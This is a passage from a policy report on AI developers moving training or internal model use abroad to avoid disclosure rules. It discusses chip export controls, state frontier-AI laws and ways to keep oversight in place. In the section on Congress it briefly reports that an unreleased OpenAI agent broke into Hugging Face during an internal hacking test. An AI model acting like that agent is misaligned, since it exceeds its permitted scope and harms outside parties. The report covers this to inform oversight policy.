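Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. In 2023 it also stopped Chinese companies from ordering the chips through foreign affiliates. Many then began renting computing power in foreign data centres, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. This was legal because the chips stayed outside China and belonged to someone else.

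Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trained their latest language models abroad to use Nvidia chips, according to The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). Training abroad had increased steadily since April 2025, when Washington moved to restrict the H20, a chip Nvidia made specially for China. According to Tan's *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026), the Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000.

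This is better evidence that a rule caused a move than almost anything on drug trials. Training abroad grew after the rules changed, and a data centre operator in Singapore told reporters that customers came for the best chips. DeepSeek provides a rough comparison, because it had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the export bans and trained its models in China. But The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* also cites a report that DeepSeek used thousands of smuggled chips, so it may have stayed in China partly because it had another way around the rule.

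ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented foreign chips supplied about a fifth of China's AI computing power in November 2026, and a third of the power suitable for training the most advanced models. These figures are rough, since in April the newsletter estimated more than a third of the total. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites a think tank's forecast of a quarter by the end of the year. ByteDance earns about a quarter of its revenue outside China and wants to use some of its Malaysian chips to serve those customers, so some of this capacity is unrelated to escaping a rule.

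These companies went abroad for chips that a foreign government had kept out of China, not to escape oversight at home. Many couldn't have trained the same models without those chips, whereas a disclosure duty would only make training at home more expensive. The Chinese cases show that a large developer can train in another country without moving its headquarters, but they provide little evidence about whether a disclosure duty would be enough to make one do so.

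Chinese companies could legally rent chips inside the United States, but they seem to have relied mainly on Southeast Asia. Tan thinks the most likely reason is that the US government can gather intelligence more easily at home. If so, some developers have already chosen where to train partly to keep a government from watching them. This is only an inference, though, and Tan acknowledges that there is little information about Chinese rentals in the United States. American cloud companies may also have been reluctant to serve direct competitors.

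Data can be harder to move than the training itself. Chinese companies are not allowed to send private data out of the country, so training that customises a model with a Chinese client's own data has to take place in China. CSIS's *Beyond the Matrix* describes a Wall Street Journal investigation from June 2025, which found that Chinese engineers had carried other training data into Malaysian data centres on hard drives.

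### Washington extends its rule

In November 2026 the US government extended its chip controls to rented computing power. The Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS, 2026) said in a press release that the aim was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will give companies with Chinese parents more than a set amount of computing power.

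ChinaTalk puts that limit at roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 newer, more powerful chips in Malaysia, which is at least 47 times the limit. Data centres that already serve such customers must get a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*.

Lancieri and colleagues' model predicts this response, but the response came about three years after Chinese companies turned to renting, long enough to train several generations of models. A developer that expects a similar delay might move even if it is sure the government will act eventually. The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* reports that some companies also contacted foreign data centres to reserve chips before the new rule, because they expected Washington to tighten its restrictions.

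The rule may also be hard to defend in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously advised that export controls didn't cover the service of providing computing power. BIS had also supported a bill that would give it authority to control that service. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, but it has not become law. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule firmly.

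It is too early to measure the effects. Lin cites a Reuters report of 26 November that the Chinese developer Zhipu was behind schedule with its GLM-5.5 model, and that the restrictions could delay it into 2027. The rule was a week old at the time, so it can't explain much of the delay up to then. American companies' efforts to stop Chinese developers from training on American models' answers may also have affected Zhipu.

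### Getty Images v Stability AI

An English copyright case shows how the location of training can decide whether a law applies. In 2023 the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, in the High Court, accusing it of copying millions of Getty's photographs to train the model. English copyright law covers copying in the United Kingdom, and Getty dropped this part of its claim during the trial in June 2025 because it had no evidence that the training took place there.

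Getty then argued that Stability had infringed its copyright by bringing the trained model into Britain. The High Court rejected this in November 2025, holding that Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" because it doesn't store the photographs. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim, over images that reproduced its watermark. That December, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on whether the model could be an infringing copy. If Getty won the appeal, training abroad would be a much weaker defence, because a developer could be liable for bringing the model into Britain.

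So a London company with customers in Britain escaped a British claim because its computers were elsewhere. However, there is no evidence that Stability trained its model abroad to avoid such claims. It rented its chips from a large American cloud company, as many start-ups do. Getty also sued it in the United States, so it didn't escape the courts altogether.

### Products withheld and threats to leave

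Companies that dislike a rule have more often withheld a product than moved their research. Nussbaum (2023), in *Offshore*, gives the example of OpenAI cutting off ChatGPT in Italy. The Italian privacy regulator had objected to how the company handled personal data, and the service returned about a month later, after OpenAI made changes. In 2024 Apple delayed a set of AI features in the EU, blaming the EU's competition rules, and released them there the following spring. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, excluded people and companies based in the EU.

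These decisions put European users at some disadvantage, but they don't show that anyone moved training. Apple and Meta already did most of their AI development in the United States. Withholding a product is also the opposite of regulatory arbitrage, because the company gives up some sales.

AI companies have mostly not carried out threats to leave. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave, and it later opened offices in Dublin, Paris and Munich. In August 2024 OpenAI warned that a California safety bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The governor vetoed the bill, so the warning was never tested. In September 2025 he signed a lighter bill, based mainly on disclosure, and OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters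 in San Francisco.

This record is reassuring, but the companies may have stayed because their threats to leave worked. They helped to weaken the rules they stayed under. The EU softened its draft rules for general-purpose models, and California dropped some of the strictest parts of the vetoed bill. The companies have also put up with San Francisco's high rents and wages for years, which suggests that they value its engineers and investors enough to accept a modest disclosure burden.

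Some companies do leave a state over its laws. In 2024 Elon Musk announced that he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and X from California to Texas, citing a California law on gender identity in schools. But that law had nothing to do with AI, and a company can move its headquarters without moving its researchers or computers.

### Where the chips and staff are

Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The Endowment expects the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on such clusters in 2026. Many AI researchers also work in the United States, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Companies publish much less about where their researchers work than about where they plan to build data centres.

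American companies also operate 48%, by investment value, of the 775 data centre projects outside the United States that Veld and Baker studied in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*. Suppose that 75 of every 100 clusters are in the United States, all run by American companies, and that these companies also run 12 of the other 25. About one in seven of their 87 clusters would then be abroad. This is only a rough guide because the two sources measure different things, but it suggests that American developers already have access to substantial foreign capacity.

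In May 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a planned 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. That November, Musk's xAI and the Saudi company Humain announced plans for a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia. Together, the two projects would equal less than 3% of the 56 gigawatts of data centre capacity that ChinaTalk expects the United States to have by the end of 2026. Tan reports that large American cloud companies are also investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, about 3% of what Carnegie expects American technology companies to spend in 2026 alone.

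The reasons companies give for building data centres abroad have little to do with oversight of AI models. In the United States, developers struggle to get enough electricity from the grid and face slow permits and local opposition, while Gulf states offer energy and capital. Permits are also a form of regulation, but they cover buildings and power lines. However, once a company has built a large data centre in Abu Dhabi for the electricity, it can train a model there for any other reason, including to avoid oversight, at little extra cost.

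### Could a frontier company leave the United States?

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that the president could easily stop a leading developer from leaving, and probably would. To escape American control, a company would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property. The president can tighten export controls on chips without asking Congress. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, he can also respond to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad by blocking transactions in which foreigners have an interest. Redwood thinks this power could cover transfers of money and of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

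A company couldn't easily leave the United States in secret. Smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, whereas a leading developer would need millions. If the company left its chips behind, the US government could press manufacturers not to sell it new ones. The company would have no good substitute, since Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that the Chinese company Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. It would also lose American investors, and any bank that wanted to keep doing business in the United States would have to avoid it.

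Critics reply that a government that has let Nvidia sell chips to China might not be so strict with a company moving to Canada. Redwood Research answers that chip sales earn money for American companies, while a departure would mostly benefit another country. A second objection is that today's chips will soon be out of date, so over several years it matters more where companies install new ones. This is a reasonable point about a slow departure, but Washington's influence over manufacturers would apply to the new chips too.

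Redwood Research also claims that moving the company's intellectual property would be illegal. Critics doubt that export controls apply to model weights, and the November 2026 rule supports their view. It formally removed the Biden administration's export category for model weights, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The president could still try to use his emergency powers to block a transfer. Overall, Redwood Research makes a convincing case that a whole company couldn't leave quickly against the government's wishes.

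### A single training run abroad

A company that only wants to avoid a disclosure duty could train one model in Malaysia, through a subsidiary that rents a cluster there, and keep everything else in San Francisco. The chips would already be abroad, the staff could log in from California, and the payment would look like any other cloud bill. This would avoid most of the obstacles that Redwood Research describes.

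Redwood Research expects the government to oppose gradual moves as well. As evidence, it cites a Biden-era rule that would have made companies keep at least half of their computing power in the United States, although the Trump administration dropped it. The government's newest rule is more permissive towards American companies. It requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts recipients with American parents if the supplier files monthly reports. Those reports list the chips, quantities and parties, but don't have to describe the models that the company will train.

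Exporting chips to the Gulf still requires a US licence, so the US government can set terms. The Decoder reports that in 2024 the government made G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, sell its stakes in Chinese firms to keep its access to Nvidia chips. In principle, the government could also demand information about the models that American companies train in the Gulf.

American developers may soon find it easier to get enough chips abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s in foreign data centres, roughly as much computing power as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. If the new rule forces many of these companies out, the data centres' owners will need other customers. The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* reports that most analysts expect Malaysia to lose the most from weaker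 Chinese demand. Malaysian data centres may therefore offer American developers good prices.

A company might also hesitate to keep its most valuable model in a building that someone else owns, and it could lose customers or government contracts if news of the move leaked. Its managers would still be in California, where officials can question or fine them. If the company can't leave the United States, it remains subject to American law, so training one model in Malaysia would help it avoid a rule tied to the location of the computers but not a rule that applied to the company itself.

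### What "location" means

Suppose a model's weights are stored and run on a server in Malaysia, engineers in San Francisco decide what the model does, and its users are in London, where the benefits and many of the risks may appear. All three countries have some claim to regulate the model. Unless the law defines where the relevant activity takes place, the developer can argue that it took place in whichever country has the lightest rules.

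In 2023, Nussbaum imagined a more elaborate version in which a Bermuda holding company licenses a model from an Irish firm, runs it in a Brazilian data centre to produce election misinformation, and sends the profits to Guernsey. He compares this to shipowners registering ships in Panama or Liberia to avoid stricter safety and labour rules. He argues that AI developers should find this easier than shipowners do, because ships are large and easy to track. But a shipowner can often register in Panama and still use ports around the world. Nussbaum also acknowledges that the most capable AI systems belong mainly to large companies with a lot to lose, and expects the problem to grow as models become smaller and cheaper.

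ByteDance's project in Malaysia is almost as spread out, though its reported purpose was ordinary research and business. Its cloud supplier has a holding company in the Cayman Islands, and ByteDance has AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle. The American chip rules address this by applying to a buyer based on its parent company. BIS (2026) confirmed in guidance from May 2026 that exporters need a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if the buyer is a subsidiary in Singapore. The November rule also applies when someone uses the chips to train models for Chinese companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

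| | Stability AI | ByteDance's Malaysian project | An invented American developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Headquarters | London | Beijing | San Francisco |
| Computers | Outside the UK | Malaysia | Malaysia |
| Users | Worldwide, including the UK | ByteDance's researchers and customers | The company's own staff |
| What the rule looks at | Where the copying took place | The parent company's headquarters | Depends on the disclosure law |
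| Result | Getty dropped its training claim | The supplier needs an American licence | Might escape a rule based on the computers' location |

### Internal use compared with a drug trial

A company that runs its first-in-human trial abroad needs a hospital, staff and volunteers in the other country. A company that wants to use an AI model internally abroad only has to copy the model's weights and rent enough chips there to run it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a connection of ten gigabits a second can send in about 27 minutes.

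The staff would then use the model from the same desks as before, so the move might be mostly a formality. However, a company that uses its model heavily, for example to write most of its software, needs many chips and can't always find them abroad at short notice. But a company that wanted to keep only its newest model away from a regulator could move that one and leave the rest at home.

Outsiders would have trouble noticing if a company moved AI training or internal use abroad. The data centre's owner may not know what the model does, because cloud companies generally don't monitor their customers' work, although Tan notes that they have the technical means to. A customer can also hide behind a shell company or divide the work among several data centres. And there would be no patients who could complain if something went wrong, as the volunteers who sued over the herpes vaccine did.

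However, an investigator would have one advantage over the FDA. When a drug company moves a trial to Shanghai, most of the witnesses and records are there. A developer that moves only the computers abroad leaves the engineers, their emails and the records of rental payments at home, where a court can demand testimony and documents and an unhappy employee can report what the model is doing.

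## Rules that would reach AI development abroad

Most existing disclosure laws would still cover a San Francisco developer that trains its models in Malaysia, because they depend on whether a model is sold, how large the company is or how much computing the training used, not on where the computers are. The laws differ most in how they treat internal use.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A developer that trains a model in Malaysia and sells it in Germany has the same duties as one that trains in Paris. Both must document how they trained and tested the model, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that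 the Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

The Act's binding articles on models start to apply when a model is released on the EU market, so a company that uses its most powerful model only in its own Californian offices has a good argument that the Act doesn't apply. According to one of the Act's recitals, the numbered explanations that precede its articles, the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, but recitals only help judges to interpret a law.

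Under another recital, the Act's duty to have a copyright policy applies wherever a model was trained, so that nobody gains an advantage by training under weaker rules. That would close the gap that helped Stability AI in Britain, but it is doubtful whether a recital can extend EU copyright law to copying in Texas.

### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws for "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The heaviest duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Under the Californian law, as copied in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. When they release a model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments. They must also send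 the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

SB 53 doesn't mention where training or internal use takes place. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model or started to. So the San Francisco company with a cluster in Malaysia would still have to send California its summaries. A developer can make these summaries uninformative by assessing very little, although it must follow its own published plan and must not make misleading statements about the risks.

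New York's law is easier to avoid. The duties in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* cover only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A company could sell one model in New York and use a more capable one internally in Malaysia. The law would not cover the second model as long as nobody in New York helped to develop or run it. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

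MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that this limit could protect the law in court. Under the Dormant Commerce Clause doctrine, American courts can strike down state laws that unduly burden trade with other states or countries. California's law has no such limit, so it covers more but may be more vulnerable to this kind of challenge.

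The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it also takes effect on 1 January, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). It is the only one of the three to require a yearly independent audit. The version that the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires the audits and published safety plans from 2028. A company must file a statement about its owners and offices only if it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, but the duty to report on internal use is not limited to such companies.

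| Law | What triggers the duties | Is internal use covered? | Effect of moving the computers abroad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Releasing a model on the EU market | Mostly not | None for models released in the EU |
| California SB 53 | Training a frontier model, with more duties for large companies | Yes, through regular summaries | None under the wording of the law |
| New York RAISE Act | The same, if the model is at least partly developed, deployed or operating in New York | Yes, through regular summaries | Can free an internal model that has no other link to New York |
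| Illinois SB 315 | The same as in California, plus a filing by companies active in the state | Yes, through regular summaries | None for the summaries |

The law firm Crowell & Moring concludes in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* that the three laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. That reading is reasonable for models on sale, but it is too broad for New York's law when outsiders never use the model.

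The penalties are small. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and Illinois has the same limits. A company with something to hide could break the law at home for less than the cost of renting a foreign cluster. These laws are therefore unlikely to drive anyone abroad, but they also give a determined company little reason to comply.

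### What Congress might do

Disclosure at the point of sale can come too late. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that an AI agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test of hacking ability (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). The test used a model that OpenAI hadn't released, so an outside company was harmed before any sale.

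Two days after the disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous AI system. The bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing, so it would probably not have applied to the breach that preceded it.

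The FRONTIER Act, a separate House bill, is closer to a national disclosure law. It would require large developers to publish information about their models, undergo audits and report incidents, according to its sponsors' summary in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). As introduced, it would have stopped states from adding their own requirements on these subjects. On 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, released an outline of a new version that would let stricter state laws survive, a change described in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but she did not release the text. American courts generally assume that a federal law applies only inside the country unless Congress clearly states otherwise, so whether the bill covers a model that an American company uses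 only in Malaysia could depend on a few words in that text.

None of this is law. In mid-September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached a vote of the full House. Democrats won both chambers in November, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. The administration has also been trying to remove state rules. A December 2025 executive order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

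### Disclosure as a condition of sale

A national law could require a developer to report on a model's whole history before selling it in the country, even if the developer had moved its work abroad. The report would state where the developer trained the model, what tests it ran, when internal use began and what went wrong.

Like the FDA's rule on foreign trial data, such a law would reveal early risks only afterwards. To improve it, lawmakers could adapt the medical journals' rule on registration. Developers would have to register each frontier model before internal use begins, in any country, and would be penalised for late registration when they apply to sell the model or a successor. The government would then have a record of models that companies later abandoned.

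The penalty has to be one that the government would impose. Banning the sale of a model that millions of people want would be politically difficult, and developers know this, so the threat of a delay is more believable. Suppose a product would earn $20 billion a year in the country, and the law postpones its release by 30 days if the developer failed to register an earlier internal model. The delay would cost the developer about $1.6 billion in sales. In the invented example from the chapter on when moving pays, a developer stood to gain $400 million by moving an internal model abroad. A one-in-four chance of a $1.6 billion loss would cancel that gain, although the true loss would be smaller if customers bought the product a month later.

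The condition fails if the developer never sells anything that depends on the internal model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of a company that uses a powerful model to trade on financial markets. The company could make billions without asking permission to sell a product.

### Duties on the company and its affiliates

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the company instead of the model. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous year or plans to do so in the current one. A covered company could have to disclose at regular intervals whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or deploying. It would also report major decisions between those dates. The trading company would have to report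 too, because the duty doesn't depend on a sale.

This approach avoids some awkward questions about what counts as a new model, since developers constantly adjust existing models and combine them with other software. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that two models can be more dangerous together than apart. One might be a capable agent that lacks information about biological weapons, and the other a weak model that has it. A report on the company could cover the combination, which separate reports on each model might omit.

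A spending threshold also adapts better to technical change than a limit on training calculations. A limit of 10²⁶ calculations would almost certainly have missed OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, which outperformed many larger models in coding and mathematics. The same limit will eventually cover too many models as well. According to Crowell & Moring, only a handful exceed it now, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

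Drug law offers little precedent because it mostly regulates products. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this approach suits drugs, which rarely become riskier after leaving the factory, but not AI systems, whose safety depends on how the developer runs them from day to day. They prefer the example of banks, which face different rules depending on their size. Pathogen research provides another example, since American life-science grants now require a promise covering the recipient's other foreign work as well as the funded project.

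A company might split its research among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat connected companies as one. Bank regulators ask who controls a firm, and under labour law several businesses can count as a single employer. They also expect such splits to be obvious in an industry with so few large developers.

The state laws leave a related gap. They count affiliates' revenue in determining whether a developer is large, but the duties fall on the developer that trained the model. If a Singaporean subsidiary trains a model for its San Francisco parent, the subsidiary is the obvious developer, and California may struggle to enforce anything against it. The parent could claim that the model isn't one of "its" frontier models. California might answer that the parent "initiated" the training, a word the law includes.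 A national law could settle this by requiring the parent to report on every frontier model that it or a company under its control trains, stores or uses.

Joint ventures would still be hard to cover. A developer that owns 40% of a company in Abu Dhabi may not control it, but could have the right to use everything it builds, so the law should also cover models that a developer pays for or has special access to. But this wider definition brings in more ordinary business partners, some of which will be unable to get the information the law requires.

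### Naming the models that helped

Developers increasingly use existing models to write code, produce training data and check the answers of new models. A law could require a company to list those existing models when it sells the new one. Suppose a company uses model A only inside a Malaysian data centre, where A writes half the training data for model B. To sell B in the United States, the company would have to name A and hand over A's safety tests, so the regulator would learn about a model the company never intended to disclose.

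The FDA similarly requires companies to summarise earlier foreign trials when they apply to start American ones, but a regulator can't easily notice when a trial is missing. A list of helpers would have the same weakness. Records of who used which model would help regulators find omissions, if the law required companies to keep them.

It is hard to decide how much help should count. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer whose large model discovers a better design for AI systems, and who then uses that design to train a smaller model below the legal limit. They ask whether the law should cover the smaller model, and whether the answer changes if human researchers also played a large part. These questions matter less if the law already covers the company, because the answer then determines only which names go on a list, rather than whether the law applies at all.

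The list could also become very long. If every model had four helpers, a list covering three generations could contain 84 models. The rule could let companies stop tracing each line when they reach a model on which they have already filed a report. Companies would then spend most of their effort on undisclosed models, which the regulator knows least about. The duty could also be limited to frontier models that produced training data, wrote a substantial part of the training software or graded the new model's answers.

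New York's experience suggests that developers might resist rules that reach AI development abroad. The original RAISE Act covered "distilled" models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one. MultiState reports that lawmakers left them out of the final definition. A developer can therefore sell a distilled model in New York without having to report on the larger model under that law, if the larger model stays elsewhere.

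### Public money and government contracts

A government can withhold contracts for AI services, research grants or access to public computing resources from a company unless the company reports on all its frontier models, including those it uses only abroad. The government needs no new power over foreign territory, because the company agrees to the terms in return for the contract, grant or access. If the company falsely certifies that it has complied, an American agency could also use the False Claims Act, as it now can with grants for pathogen research.

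As with the Wuhan institute, the condition works only if losing the money would matter to the recipient. Suppose a developer earns a profit of $50 million a year from federal contracts. Even if a five-year ban were certain, it would cost the developer only $250 million, less than the $400 million that the hypothetical developer saved by moving. An agency that has built its work around one developer's model will also be reluctant to drop that model over a late report.

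Conditions on public funding can also discourage disclosure laws. The executive order of December 2025 made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme, so a state that kept a strict disclosure law could lose that funding.

### Reports from cloud providers

Companies that rent out AI chips could report any customer who uses enough of them to train or run a frontier model. The regulator could then check the developer's own account against a second source. Pathogen research has a partial precedent in the rule that NIH-funded scientists must buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders. In both cases, the government relies on a supplier because it can't watch every laboratory or data centre.

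President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set reporting thresholds of 10²⁶ calculations for training a model and 10²⁰ calculations a second for a computing cluster, according to Caputo. A cluster with that capacity could do 10²⁶ calculations in under 12 days at full speed, or in about a month at a more realistic 40%. The cluster threshold therefore identifies places where someone could train a frontier model, even if the developer doesn't report doing so. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office.

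The chip rule of November 2026 is a starting point, since suppliers must already file monthly reports on certain exports to data centres with American parents. Adding a question about whether anyone will use the chips to train or run a frontier model would take little extra work, although a cloud company often couldn't answer it accurately.

The regulator would have to combine reports from different cloud providers to catch customers who split their work among them. Foreign providers might refuse to report. The largest developers, such as Google, often own their data centres, so the supplier and the customer are the same company and cloud reporting does little to expose their work. Cloud reporting is most useful against a developer that rents computers in secret.

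### Chips and model weights

The United States has more influence over foreign data centres than most countries do because it controls exports of the chips they use. It could license those exports on the condition that anyone who trains a frontier model on the chips files a disclosure report. The American law on trial registration similarly covers some foreign trials because the drug was made in the United States.

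In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to make other countries' access to advanced chips depend partly on security. Under the system Caputo describes, most countries could import up to 50,000 advanced chips a year, and organisations that met strict security requirements could get more. The Trump administration abandoned the plan. A future government could revive it and add disclosure to the requirements, which should cost an honest data centre operator much less than new security.

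Such a licence would be hard to enforce. The threat to withhold chips is strongest before delivery and much weaker once the chips are running in Malaysia. The data centre's owner would have to enforce the condition against its own customers, and some owners may be unreliable. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer, helped provide restricted chips to China. Members of Congress have responded by seeking tighter export controls in the annual defence bill. If Congress tightens the controls for security reasons, it could add a disclosure condition at the same time, though foreign governments might then see disclosure as part of the contest with China.

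Export controls on model weights could in principle stop a company from sending an unreported model abroad. They would be hard to enforce because weights are easy to copy. The government also dropped its export category for them in November 2026. A duty to notify the regulator before sending a frontier model to another country would be less burdensome than a licence, and the company's own records could later show whether it had complied.

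### Common standards and certified countries

Moving research to another country does little to avoid oversight if the rules there are the same. In medicine, regulators agreed on a shared standard of good clinical practice so that they could accept data from one another's trials. AI regulators could agree on a common disclosure form and accept a report that a developer had already filed with another government.

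The state laws take a small step in this direction. California can let a developer meet its duty to report incidents by following a federal standard that is at least as strict. An Illinois bill went further and would have let companies use their European paperwork in the state. It would have accepted a developer's safety plan if the developer agreed to follow the requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which covers codes of practice.

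Mutual recognition can also let developers avoid the stricter regulator. If France and Ireland accept each other's reports, a developer will file in whichever country asks fewer questions. To prevent this, the countries would need to check each other's work and withdraw recognition from a regulator that became too lenient, which allies are often reluctant to do.

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify countries whose laws and enforcement met a common standard. Each government would regulate the developers on its own territory. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export advanced chips and other inputs to those countries. A country that let developers avoid oversight would therefore lose trade. The model comes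 partly from civil aviation, where an international body audits how well governments oversee the safety of their airlines.

Certification discourages developers from moving abroad and countries from hosting them. If Malaysia lost its certificate, the San Francisco developer might be unable to sell a model trained there, and Malaysian data centres might be unable to buy chips. Malaysia would therefore have a reason to watch its data centres' foreign customers.

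Such a system would probably fail if the United States or China refused to join. Most advanced chips are in the United States, and other countries could hardly ban every import made with the help of American AI. Even between members, it would be hard to show whether an engineer had used an uncertified model to design a car. A club of a few chip-producing and chip-buying allies, of the kind Lancieri and colleagues think possible, is more plausible than a global organisation. It could start with disclosure before trying anything stricter.

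Certification could also become a formality. China's adoption of the international standard for clinical trials didn't prevent the death of the girl in Shanghai. An inspector who visits a ministry may find excellent rules without learning what happens in the country's data centres.

### A faster and more private process at home

The cheapest remedy may be to make disclosure so easy that few companies would pay to avoid it. Operation TrialBlazer is based on the same reasoning, applied to early drug trials.

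The state laws already limit the burden on developers. California accepts the safety document that a developer publishes with its model if it contains the required information. Summaries about internal use are exempt from public records requests, and the emergency office must restrict which staff can see them. Developers can also remove trade secrets from published documents, but must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years.

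Keeping disclosures confidential can greatly reduce the penalty needed to stop a developer from moving abroad. In the earlier example, a disclosure duty cost a hypothetical developer $370 million, including $150 million because rivals might learn a training method. Moving cost $100 million, so an expected penalty of $270 million would be enough to keep the developer at home. If the report stayed secret, the duty would cost $220 million, and an expected penalty of $120 million would be enough.

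A single federal form for incident reports would also help. California gives developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. The industry group CCIA estimates that replacing state AI laws with a national standard would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure relies on the group's own assumptions, and most of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it isn't evidence that having different incident forms in each state would make a developer leave.

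An easy disclosure process can become useless, because a regulator that receives only a short summary every three months may not recognise a dangerous model, and secrecy prevents outside experts from pointing out what it has missed. The Illinois audits are a compromise. The auditor can see unredacted material, but the developer can require the auditor to view it on the developer's premises and can forbid copying. The public then receives a redacted report. This protects secrets better than sending everything to a government office, though a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor may look for an agreeable one. Illinois forbids other financial ties between the two and doesn't let payment depend on the result.

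### Checking what happens abroad

Any rule that covers foreign data centres faces the objection that officials can't verify the reports it requires. Malaysia doesn't have to admit American inspectors, and China's data security law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official permission. The FDA has the same problem when hospitals refuse to admit its inspectors.

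The regulator can reduce the problem by placing the duty on the company at home. It can require the developer to keep copies of training records in California and to rent only from data centres whose contracts allow an independent auditor to visit. If the owner of a data centre refuses a visit, the regulator can treat the report as incomplete and delay the product's release. Employees can also help by reporting serious dangers. Illinois forbids developers to punish those who do, but protects only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer at a Malaysian contractor would probably not qualify, but a national law could extend the protection to such people.

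Under these rules, hiding a model would require several people to lie in documents that a court could later obtain. That is riskier than staying silent when no law requires disclosure, though some hidden models would still go undetected.

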